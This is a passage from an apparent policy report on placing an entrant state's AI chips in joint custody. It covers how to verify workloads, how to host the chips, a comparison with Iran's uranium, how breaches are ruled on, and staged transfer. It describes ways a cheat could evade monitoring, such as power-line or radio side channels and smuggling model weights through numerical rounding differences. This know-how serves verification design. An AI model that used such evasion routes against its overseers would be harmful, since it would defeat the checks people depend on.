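The third use is research that both sides want to share, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an event summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed audits in which the developer does not share its model and the auditor does not share its tests. The entrant could have its models tested this way without learning the questions, some of which might be classified.

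Safety testing would probably use only a small fraction of 100,000 chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if specially secured chips are scarce, states could reserve them for evaluating the finished model and leave the training run unverified. Testing is therefore a good first use, when the parties have secured only a few racks, but it would not make up for much of what the entrant had given up.

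### The secrets each side could lose

The entrant would worry about having its companies' models, its researchers' code and its patients' records in a building that others help to control. The founding members would worry that the entrant might have altered the firmware, added a component to a circuit board or changed the chips so that the hardware copied the project's work and sent it back to the entrant.

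Changing the silicon would be hard for an entrant that bought its chips from Nvidia, because it would have to compromise a foreign factory. Altered firmware or an extra component is more likely. A state with its own chip industry has more options, some of them almost invisible. Naci Cankaya of MIRI, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip design by changing only the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon, without adding parts or altering the layout.

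Testing cannot rule out that chips have been altered. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors who find nothing wrong in a sample therefore learn little about the remaining chips. Destroying 1,000 of the entrant's 100,000 chips would cost about $31 million, and if only one chip had been altered, the inspectors would have a 1 percent chance of finding it. One altered chip might be all that a spy needed.

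Altered hardware still needs a way to get information out of the building. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on a power line, below about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, a spy would need about 250 years to extract a one-terabyte model but only 80 seconds to send a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method, so limiting these channels protects the project's models far better than its ideas.

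*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences against tampering and finds that none is sufficient alone. It recommends the strongest assurance for the chips that would do the most harm if compromised. A joint project could apply the same principle to its workloads. The founding members' chips would handle unreleased models and new algorithms, while the entrant's chips would run the entrant's civilian services and project work based on public data. The entrant might prefer this too, since its private data would stay on hardware it had chosen.

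Separation would also limit sabotage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 chips would suffer about 48 interruptions a day, and an entrant that wanted to slow the project could hide deliberate faults among them. The founding members could compare the failure rate of the entrant's chips with that of their own, but a small excess might mean only that the entrant's hardware was older.

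### Checking a job without reading it

Suppose the entrant runs a translation service on some of the chips and declares that they do no training. The founding members want evidence, and the entrant refuses to show them its customers' documents. Cankaya's working paper sets out a procedure for this kind of problem:

1. **Record.** The entrant keeps a signed log of which model, software and chips it used for each job.
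2. **Commit.** A device on each cable leaving the cluster copies the traffic and turns every batch into a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the hash, but nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the data. The founding members receive the hashes and the entrant keeps the data.
3. **Challenge.** Later, the founding members pick some hashes at random. The entrant must feed the matching data and log entries into a sealed set of computers.
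4. **Re-run.** Those computers confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the job and compare the results.
5. **Report.** If everything matches, only a confirmation leaves the sealed computers. If not, they identify the suspicious hashes, and the two sides investigate.

The entrant cannot invent an innocent history at the third step, because it committed to the real data at the second. However, the founding members might guess the data behind a hash. A hash of one short word is easy to crack by trying every word, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing longer passages together.

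The two sides also have to agree on who supplies the sealed computers and where to put them. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Cankaya proposes keeping the computers inside the monitored site, so that not even encrypted secrets leave it. Each side and a third party would bring their own machines. All three sets of machines would receive the same data, and no result would leave the site unless all three agreed. The only components that all the parties would have to trust are simple ones, such as glass fibre splitters, which they could examine under a microscope. Nuclear researchers have built devices on a similar principle. One of them, CIVET, analyses the radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

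**How many jobs to check.** If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks will catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 3,000 checks, the founding members would have a 95 percent chance of catching an entrant that falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not rise with the size of the site, so the method is practical for 100,000 chips. A failed check would not prove bad faith, because hardware faults can also cause a mismatch. The parties should agree beforehand on how to investigate failed checks.

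Random checks can miss a job that produces no traffic. For example, the entrant might train a model in secret and leave it on the chips for later. The founding members would therefore also have to add up the chip-hours used by verified jobs and compare them with the total available. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If verified jobs account for 70 million, the other 2 million would be enough for about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and four such months would exceed 10²⁵. Idle time and repairs could easily leave a gap of that size, so inspectors would need evidence that the chips had really been idle during the unaccounted hours.

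The same job can give different answers because AI chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a cheat can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits for each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces. In their worst case, a cheat could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days. The remedy is to record details such as the software version and the number of requests the chip handled together, then repeat the arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has done this for a small model, but not yet efficiently enough for routine use.

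Training a model is harder to check than running a translation service. The chips in a training run exchange so much data that inspectors must either treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or sample very fast internal links. This is another reason to reserve the entrant's guaranteed time for running existing models. The joint project's training needs less of this inspection, since staff from several states would already be supervising it.

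### Confidential computing and sealed enclosures

Some chips already offer a quicker method. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, explains that a chip can prove to an outsider that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing adds a protected area inside the chip where the machine's operator cannot read the data, and the chip provides evidence of which code is running. The entrant could process medical records this way, and the founding members could confirm that it was running the code they had approved.

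Confidential computing would require both sides to trust the chip's maker and the secrecy of the keys inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Confidential computing would still be a useful second check on the network records, because an attacker would have to defeat two systems with different weaknesses.

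Neither system works if someone can add an unmonitored cable or open a server. Tamper-evident enclosures around the chips, racks or cables would show visible damage if someone broke into them, while filters and jammers could block signals sent through power lines or the air. Cankaya does not consider seals sufficient on their own and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will monitor the equipment. Custody helps because the entrant could not send its own electricians into a jointly run site unobserved, whereas most verification proposals deal with a state that owns the building under inspection.

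### What has been tested

The largest gap is between methods that work on a few machines and a system that could withstand attack by a government. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial on 16 H100s in a government-funded research institute. The equipment checks where the chips are, which model they have loaded and whether their activity matches signed job records. The institute's own experts will attack the system without showing Lucid their plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid says this is not "a treaty-grade verification stack". An entrant with 100,000 chips would need such a system to work on more than 6,000 times as many chips as the trial uses.

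The engineering firm Amodo is working on the re-running step. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running checks on one rack of Nvidia H200s.

| Method | Built or being tested | Still a design | Reported cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records and network taps | Stock exchanges already record traffic with similar taps, and Lucid Computing is testing signed job records | A tap that rival states could both rely on | Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months for a demonstration, and put a year's storage for 100,000 chips at no more than about €22.5 million |
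| Re-running samples | Amodo's pilot on one rack | Sealed computers that protect both sides' secrets at full scale | Cankaya aims for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally 1 percent |
| Confidential computing | Available on some leading chips | Reliable protection against a capable state | No new chips needed where the feature exists, but no published cost for a joint site |
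| Tamper-evident enclosures | Seals, cameras and shielded rooms | Cheap protection for an entire data centre | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expected one design for existing chips to take under two years to develop and test |

*Verification for International AI Governance* estimated in 2025 that, with serious effort, specialised monitoring devices might take only months to design, build and deploy, but that effort has barely begun. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on the problem full time and that total spending so far was under £15 million. Milton has a commercial interest in more funding, but Lucid also reports that several parts of the work are behind schedule and that nobody has begun adversarial tests of re-running.

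An entrant that joined in 2027 could not count on any of this being ready. The custodian would have to rely on slower links between groups of chips, a short list of approved models, and staff from both sides to authorise each large job. These measures would expose more of the entrant's business than hashes would, so the entrant might move only its less sensitive services to the site at first.

### Dividing the computing time

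Suppose the site has one million H100-equivalents, of which the entrant supplied 100,000, or 10 percent. The agreement guarantees the entrant a share of the site's computing time. A 10 percent share would give back all the time its chips provide, and a 5 percent share would give back half. If an hour at the site is worth as much to the entrant as an hour at home, then

yearly loss = $1.9 billion × (1 − guaranteed share ÷ 10 percent).

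The effect on the signal follows from the earlier example, in which admission was worth $8 billion to any entrant and a secret programme was worth another $6 billion to a deceptive one. The table assumes five years of custody, constant revenue, and checks that prevent secret training during the guaranteed time.

| Guaranteed share of the site | Sincere entrant gives up | Deceptive entrant gives up | Who would join |
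|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $9.5 billion | $15.5 billion | Neither |
| 2.5 percent | $7.1 billion | $13.1 billion | Only the sincere entrant |
| 5 percent | $4.8 billion | $10.8 billion | Only the sincere entrant |
| 7.5 percent | $2.4 billion | $8.4 billion | Only the sincere entrant |
| 10 percent | Nothing | $6 billion | Both |

With these numbers, an honest state would join and a cheat would stay out if the share is between about 1.6 and 7.9 percent. If the share is smaller, the honest state would stay out too, and if it is larger, the cheat would also join. Within the range, a larger share reduces the honest state's losses, but the founding members would want to keep it well below the upper limit because they can only guess what a secret programme is worth.

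Monitoring how entrants use their share of chip time matters more than the exact size of the share. A 5 percent share is equivalent to 50,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. If nobody monitored that use, a deceptive entrant could run its secret programme at the custody site. It would then give up only $4.8 billion, the same as a sincere entrant, so it would join.

The agreement should also prevent the entrant from saving up its computing time. If the entrant saved its five percent share for a year, it could use the whole site for about 18 days, and one million chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in three days. A monthly allowance that expires would prevent this, and the project would use whatever the entrant did not need. Hospitals would need a minimum amount of computing every hour, so the simplest arrangement is to reserve particular racks for the entrant.

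Reserved racks also avoid the problem of leftover data. If the two sides took turns on the same machines, they would have to erase the memory at each handover. Cankaya describes a way to prove the erasure by filling the memory with random data and then asking for pieces of it. This would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its storage drives. Even a 30-minute wipe once a day would waste 2 percent of the computing time.

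A percentage can also change in value as the site grows. If the founding members added another million H100-equivalents, the entrant's 5 percent share would provide twice as much computing power, equivalent to 100,000 chips, and the entrant would no longer be giving up any computing time. Guaranteeing it a set number of H100-equivalent hours would prevent this. The entrant may object that it should benefit from newer hardware as its own chips wear out, in which case the founding members could raise the guarantee on an agreed schedule. On the original site, a share that started at 2 percent and rose by 2 percentage points a year to 10 percent in the fifth year would cost the entrant $3.8 billion, including $1.5 billion in the first year, when the founding members know least about its intentions.

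## Where the chips are kept and when they go back

A promise to return an entrant's chips gives it little assurance if the state hosting them can stop them from leaving. The host's police control the roads around the site, and its customs officers control the border. An entrant therefore needs a host that is willing and able to return the chips even if the founding members object. The founding members, however, worry that the host might return the chips before anyone has settled whether the entrant cheated.

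### Four places to keep them

| Location | Who could seize the chips most easily | What would make return believable | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founding member | The host | Its reputation with later entrants | The host gains by keeping the chips |
| A neutral state | The host, perhaps under pressure from a stronger country | Its ability to resist that pressure | A state that strong may be the founding members' rival |
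| The entrant's own soil | The entrant | The chips never leave | The founding members get little protection |
| Several members' territory | Each host, but only its own share | The entrant would hold some of the others' chips | A distrusted state gets a large site |

A founding member would be the easiest host to arrange. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 54 percent of the world's computing capacity, so a project that included it would have buildings and power to choose from. But the host would profit from keeping the chips and would also help decide whether the entrant had broken the rules. Its main reason to treat the entrant fairly would be to avoid deterring later candidates, and that reason would disappear once no other state with many chips was likely to apply.

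A neutral host has less to gain from a false accusation, but it must also be able to refuse a founding member's demands. A small country that depends on a founding member for its defence or its own supply of chips might give in during a crisis. A country powerful enough to refuse would probably be one the founding members distrusted.

If the chips stay on the entrant's soil, nobody has to promise to return them, but the founding members rely entirely on seals, locks and inspectors.

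### Spreading the chips among several members

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, consultants to the State Department proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* became known as the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led the work.

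The consultants wanted the authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries rather than rely on force to defend them. A United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the army of the country where a plant stood. If one government seized the plants and stockpiles on its territory, the seizure would warn the others, and they would not be at a disadvantage because they would have similar ones on theirs. The consultants also wanted stockpiles kept small and, where practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

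The same idea could work for chips. Suppose a joint project splits one million H100-equivalents, including the entrant's 100,000, equally among five sites in five countries. A government that seized its local site would have 200,000, and the other members would still have 800,000. If all the chips were at one site, the host government could seize them all.

Spreading the chips protects the members from falling behind a thief, but it does much less to stop the thief from training one dangerous model. At 40 percent utilisation, 200,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, however many chips the other members had. The run would take at least 30 days only if no site held more than about 96,000 chips. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be about 9,600, and the project would need more than a hundred sites, each with its own guards and inspectors.

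A site on the entrant's territory would also make the promise of return more believable. The site would hold other members' chips, so if they refused to return the entrant's chips, the entrant could refuse to release theirs. But the founding members would have to place 200,000 chips, twice as many as the entrant had handed over, within reach of a state they did not yet trust. They might open that site last or limit it to 100,000 chips.

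### Legal claims, leverage and drone strikes

Chips in a neutral country may still fall under a founding member's laws. Richardson and colleagues explain that up to three countries may claim authority over a data centre: the one where it stands, the one where its operator is headquartered, and the one whose citizens' data it holds. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

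Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share by value was 56 percent. These estimates are rough, because they use investment as a proxy for computing power and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects. Even so, an entrant that insisted on a neutral host would gain little if an American company ran the building and the United States was a founding member.

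A legal claim gives control only to those who can enforce it. A host with guards at the gate might ignore a foreign court, but an operator that earns most of its money in that court's country probably couldn't. The custodian should therefore run the site itself or hire an operator from a country that has no stake in the dispute.

Hosts can also use a data centre as leverage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) considers the risk of American companies coming to depend on sites in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A host could exploit that dependence during a diplomatic dispute, and moving the data centre would be slow and expensive. A custody host could similarly ask for a share of the computing time, a higher price for electricity or a seat on the board. It would help to agree on these terms before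 construction starts and to have a second site ready to take some of the chips.

The host may be unable to prevent a physical attack. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted their power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the data centre in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

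If that explanation is true, the data centre's function mattered more than the country it was in. A custody site that trained frontier models for several governments could attract the enemies of any of them, even in a neutral country. An attacker could stop a whole cluster by destroying its power transformers or cooling system, without hitting the chips. Brookings notes that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop a long attack by cheap drones.

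The agreement should therefore settle in advance who bears such a loss. If the entrant's chips were spread evenly over five sites and one was destroyed, it would lose 20,000 chips, worth about $625 million when new, compared with $3.1 billion if they were all at a single site. The members could share the loss in proportion to the chips each had contributed. Without such a rule, the entrant would bear its losses alone, even in a war it might have had no part in starting.

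### Iran's uranium from 2015 to 2026

The long dispute over Iran's enriched uranium shows how hard it can be to find a host that both sides will accept. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium, according to Marabayeva's *Kazakhstan open to hosting Iran's uranium stockpile if nuclear deal is reached*. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026) adds that Kazakhstan supplied Iran with 60 tonnes of natural uranium as part of the arrangement. Because Iran received replacement uranium, it did not need Russia to promise to return the original.

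Iran's larger reward was relief from sanctions, which the United States could take away. The United States left the deal in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term. Iran still had enrichment plants, so it could replace the enriched uranium it had given up. By June 2025, according to the IAEA's estimate, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. With further enrichment, that would be enough for 10 to 12 bombs.

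That month, the United States and Israel bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Inspectors have not been able to establish how much of the uranium survived or where it is. A second campaign began on 28 February 2026, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April.

In late May, after the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Kazakhstan offered to hold the uranium if all the parties agreed. According to The Times of Central Asia, the mandate of the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan covers only low-enriched uranium for reactors, so the parties would need new legal documents, funding, custody rules and probably a separate building.

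Miras Zhiyenbayev, an adviser at a university in Astana, proposed turning Kazakhstan's offer to host Iran's uranium into an escrow under IAEA supervision. According to Khodjayev's (2026) summary of the reasoning in *Will US take up Kazakhstan's offer to host Iran's uranium stockpile?*, Russian custody would tie the settlement to the war in Ukraine, and Chinese custody would add a new source of mistrust. Iran could send its uranium to Kazakhstan without seeming to surrender it to the United States.

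Washington then seemed to drop its demand that the uranium leave Iran. *美国对伊朗浓缩铀要求有变* (王, 2026) cites reports that American negotiators would let Iran dilute it with the IAEA's help. *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (AP, 2026) describes a draft memorandum that would require dilution and have the United States waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two countries signed a memorandum on 18 June and gave themselves until 17 August to reach a final agreement, but did not reach one.

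By November, Iran was firm that its enriched uranium would stay in the country. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quotes Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, saying Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material". Europa Press' *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi thought a deal was feasible if the uranium stayed in Iran for Tehran to use as it needed. The United States wanted a clear plan for eliminating the stockpile and a written guarantee that enrichment would not resume, according to an Al Arabiya report carried in Vesti.az's *СМИ*.

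Each government was also waiting for the other to prove it was serious. In Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026), Araghchi asks for guarantees that Washington is serious before the talks go further. On 6 December, Iranian media quoted him as saying that Iran did not trust the United States, but that Washington could earn its trust by meeting seven demands or by taking smaller confidence-building steps first. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that he also said Iran was better prepared for another war than it had been for the last one.

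### Whether Iran fears losing its uranium or wants a bomb

Iran may be refusing because it does not expect to get the uranium back. Rozanskij (2026), in *The Kazakh route for negotiations on Iranian uranium*, argues that only Russia and China could guarantee its return if a deal collapsed, and Trump has ruled out both as custodians. Kazakhstan suits the United States better, partly because of its disarmament record. But that record includes handing its own weapons-grade uranium to the United States in 1994, which may not reassure Iran.

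Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, whom Rozanskij quotes, expects Iran to resist giving up all its uranium at once. It would prefer to dilute some at home and keep the rest as leverage until Washington had done its part. The American withdrawal in 2018 makes this caution easy to understand. So do the terms of the June draft, because a president can cancel a sanctions waiver in a day, while Iran would need time and working centrifuges to re-enrich diluted uranium.

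Others suspect that Iran wants to keep the option of building a bomb. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is far beyond what power stations use. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) reports that Iran collapsed tunnels and mined the access points to its stockpile. It says American intelligence sources thought this could help Tehran claim that it couldn't reach the material. In November, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) described an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but still hadn't let the IAEA inspect.

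Some of this evidence fits either explanation. Blocked tunnels keep out inspectors, but they also keep out foreign soldiers sent to seize the uranium. According to an Al Jazeera report that 王 cites, Iran was prepared in May to dilute its stockpile to 3.7 and 20 percent. A state that wanted the quickest route to a bomb would be unlikely to make that offer, but the offer would not have closed that route, because uranium at 20 percent has already had most of the enrichment work a weapon requires.

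王 also cites Iranian sources who told the *New York Times* that the country's leaders thought exporting the uranium would make an attack more likely. If so, even a perfect guarantee of return would not satisfy them, because the uranium could not protect Iran while it was abroad. An entrant might feel the same about its chips if it believed the founding members treated it well only because it could still compete with them.

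Distrust explains Iran's refusal to export its uranium better than its refusal to allow inspections, because inspectors could count the uranium without removing it. After two bombing campaigns, though, Iran may also fear that inspectors' reports would help its enemies choose targets. Founding members could test an entrant's motives by offering an alternative to shipping its chips abroad, such as inspectors and hardware locks in its own data centres. An entrant that accepted strict monitoring at home but refused to ship its chips would probably be worried about getting them back. One that refused both would look more like it had something to hide.

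### Who decides that the entrant has cheated

The rules below are inferences from the nuclear cases and the incentives already described.

The agreement should define a breach by facts that inspectors can establish, without requiring proof of intent. The 1946 consultants considered this one of their plan's main strengths. Under their plan, only the authority could legally mine uranium, so anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. For chips, the breaches might be running an undeclared cluster above an agreed size, moving chips without notice, or refusing an inspection.

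The founding members should not decide alone whether a breach occurred, because they might want the chips. An entrant with a veto would never lose its chips. A better arrangement is for a technical body to report its findings and for three arbitrators to rule on them. Each side would choose one arbitrator, and a person or institution that neither side controlled would choose the third.

The panel would also need to get inspectors into suspicious buildings. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* suggested that the authority could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country concerned to grant access. Chips would need a faster procedure, because a hidden training run might finish within weeks. The panel should rule on access within days and treat a refusal as a breach.

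While the panel considers the evidence, the chips should stay in custody and keep running the entrant's civilian work, and the founding members should pause new transfers of research. To discourage the founding members from dragging out the case, the rules could require them to pay the entrant rent equal to the chips' loss of value, about $52 million a month for 100,000 H100-equivalents. The entrant would repay the rent if the panel found a breach.

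Penalties should grow with the offence. If an entrant would lose everything for hiding 200 chips, it would have no reason to stop at 200. It might instead forfeit five chips from custody for every unregistered chip it hid, so that it would forfeit 1,000 for hiding 200 and lose the full 100,000 for hiding 20,000 or more. With an even chance of detection, the entrant would expect to forfeit 2.5 chips for each one it hid. With a one-in-ten chance, it would expect to forfeit only half a chip, so the ratio would have to be much higher.

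### When the chips go back

An entrant will accept custody more easily if it can get its chips back quickly, but that would also let it rebuild its national programme. If the custodian returned 10,000 chips a month, and each batch started work on arrival, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 117 days, compared with 29 if all 100,000 went back at once. The slower return would give the other members nearly three more months to negotiate, block purchases of new chips or prepare for a competitor.

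The speed of return should therefore depend on why the chips are going back.

| Event | What happens to the chips | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The founding members reject the entrant without proving a breach | All of them go back, and the founding members pay for the move and the lost value | As fast as trucks and technicians allow |
| The entrant withdraws by choice | They go back in stages | Ten months, for example |
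| The panel finds a breach | The entrant forfeits a number in proportion to the breach | After the ruling |
| The joint project ends | Every member recovers its own | On one schedule for all members |
| War threatens the site | The custodian moves them or shuts them down, and the members share any loss | At once |

An entrant most needs protection if it is rejected, because it has done nothing wrong and has not yet received the benefits of membership. Returning its chips quickly is also less dangerous then, since it has learned little of the project's research. A member that leaves after three years takes home much more knowledge, so the founding members have better reason to delay the return of its chips.

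Someone has to carry out these rules even if the host or a founding member objects. The custodian could sign the return order in advance and leave it with the arbitrators, who would release it when one of the listed events occurred. A hostile host could still block the shipment, so the founding members could place a deposit outside the host's territory. The entrant would receive the deposit if its chips didn't arrive on time.

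### Old chips, new chips or cash

Two years after the handover, chips that cost $3.1 billion would be worth about $1.9 billion on the five-year depreciation schedule used earlier. If an agreement promised only to return "the chips", the entrant would bear the whole loss. This may be fair when an entrant withdraws by choice, particularly if it has had computing time in the meantime, but it is harder to defend when the founding members reject an honest applicant.

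If the chips are replaced with newer ones, the replacements could match either their computing power or their value. Matching the computing power of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 40,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, and the entrant would gain because the new chips would last longer. Matching their value would take $1.9 billion worth of new hardware. Either way, the supplier's government would have to license the export when its relations with the entrant had probably just broken down.

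Cash needs no export licence, and the entrant could not train a model with it until it found someone to sell it chips. If suppliers delivered only to monitored sites, the founding members could pay in full without immediately restoring the entrant's AI programme. The entrant would worry about access to the money, because a government could freeze it. Iran, for example, has asked for the release of its frozen overseas assets as part of a settlement. The money should therefore be held in a country that none of the founding members controls.

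Cash becomes more attractive to both sides as the chips age. After three years the original chips would be worth $1.25 billion to a buyer, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they could train a model in about one day that would have taken 29 days at the handover. The founding members might be willing to pay more than $1.25 billion to keep the chips from a state that wanted one particular capability, and the entrant could be better off taking the money. Under an agreement, the entrant could get its original chips back during the first year, when it would miss them most, and cash after that.

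In 2015, Iran exchanged enriched uranium for a less dangerous form of uranium. An entrant could similarly exchange some of its chips for hardware that suits hospitals and companies but is poorly suited to large training runs, such as small groups of chips with only slow links between them. Because the entrant would own the replacements from the start, it would rely less on any promise to return its chips. It would still have to trust the founding members to provide the other benefits of joining.

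### Handing over ten tranches

If the entrant ships all its chips before receiving anything, it puts $3.1 billion of hardware at risk. If it ships ten tranches of 10,000 chips and receives part of its reward after each one, it risks about $310 million at a time. The lower figure holds only if the founding members cannot take back earlier rewards. If they could cancel the entrant's membership after it had placed five tranches in custody, it would have nearly $1.6 billion at risk.

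*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed transferring American nuclear plants and secrets to an international authority in stages. The charter could forbid the authority to begin one activity until it had certified that it controlled another, and the United States would release categories of secret information as each stage required them. With chips, the custodian would certify that a batch had arrived and worked, the founding members would release a package of research or computing time, and the entrant would then ship the next batch.

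The consultants thought that the order and timing of the plan's steps could decide whether countries accepted it. They reassured American readers that the United States would still have nuclear plants on its territory if the plan broke down halfway, which was little comfort to the Soviet Union. When the United States presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, the Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first, and the two countries never agreed. An entrant and the founding members could have the same argument about who moves first at each stage.

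The tranches are equal in size, but they are not equally valuable to the founding members.

| Tranches handed over | Chips still at home | Value of chips in custody when new | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $0 | 29 days |
| 1 | 90,000 | $310 million | 32 days |
| 5 | 50,000 | $1.6 billion | 58 days |
| 8 | 20,000 | $2.5 billion | 145 days |
| 9 | 10,000 | $2.8 billion | 290 days |
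| 10 | 0 | $3.1 billion | Impossible without hidden, new or rented chips |

The first tranche of chips delays a forbidden run by three days, and the ninth delays it by 145. The founding members gain from continuing the exchange as long as they value the next tranche more than the next package of research, so they would want to give little research at first and more later.

A sincere entrant gains if each reward is worth more than the chips it gives up for it. In the earlier example, an entrant with a 5 percent share of the joint site gave up $4.8 billion over five years for an admission worth $8 billion. If both amounts are divided equally among ten tranches, the entrant gives up about $480 million per tranche and receives a benefit worth $800 million. If it could not recover a tranche that the founding members failed to pay for, it should ship the tranche only if it thought they were at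 least 60 percent likely to pay. Each payment they made would give it more reason to expect the next one.

Small steps reveal little about the entrant, though. In Kydd's model, if each side has a one-in-three chance of being benign, the first step must be at least two-thirds as large as the second to expose a hostile player. Here the first tranche is only a ninth as large as the 90,000 chips that remain. Ten equal tranches limit what the entrant can lose, but the founding members should not treat the first few as strong evidence of good faith.

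The chips should also leave quickly, because the number needed to train an equally capable model falls as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples yearly, the number needed to train one within a year would fall from 7,900 to about 3,200 over ten monthly tranches, or to about 500 if the tranches left every three months. The founding members could reduce the risk that the entrant trains such a model on its remaining chips by placing inspectors at all its data centres on the first day, before any chips leave.

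### Why the last tranche is the hardest

A deceptive entrant that needs only 10,000 chips for its secret programme can hand over the first nine tranches without harming that programme. If every tranche earned the same reward, the entrant would collect $7.2 billion in benefits, give up $4.3 billion, and stop there with a profit of $2.9 billion. The tenth tranche would bring another $800 million but end the programme, which the entrant values at $6 billion.

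The founding members could prevent this by saving most of the reward for the end.

| Payment schedule | Sincere entrant after nine tranches | Sincere entrant after ten | Deceptive entrant after nine tranches | Deceptive entrant after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 million for each tranche | Gains $2.9 billion | Gains $3.2 billion | Gains $2.9 billion | Loses $2.8 billion |
| $400 million for each of the first nine, then $4.4 billion | Loses $0.7 billion | Gains $3.2 billion | Loses $0.7 billion | Loses $2.8 billion |

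Under the second schedule, the deceptive entrant cannot profit by stopping at any stage, so it should not start. But after nine tranches the sincere entrant is $700 million behind and has to trust the founding members to make a final payment of $4.4 billion, which is the kind of exposure staging was supposed to avoid.

The founding members' incentive to pay is also weakest at the end, when the most is at stake. Until then, they would lose the remaining tranches by breaking their word. Once the tenth has arrived, they have nothing more to gain from the transfer itself, and an entrant that foresees this may hold the tenth tranche back. The founding members may then doubt that the ninth is worth paying for, since the most dangerous chips would stay at home, and the same reasoning can undermine each earlier step. Governments also care about their reputations and future cooperation, so the process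 need not collapse.

A simultaneous exchange would help with the last step. The founding members could deposit the final package with a third party before the tenth tranche leaves. The third party would release it when the custodian certified that the chips had arrived. This would work well for money and computing hours. Research is riskier, because the third party would have to protect valuable secrets from everyone, including the entrant.

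The parties could also avoid having a final tranche. If the chips last five years, the entrant would need to replace about 20,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents each year. If the replacements also went into custody, and the founding members released new research every year in return, each side would always have something to lose by stopping.
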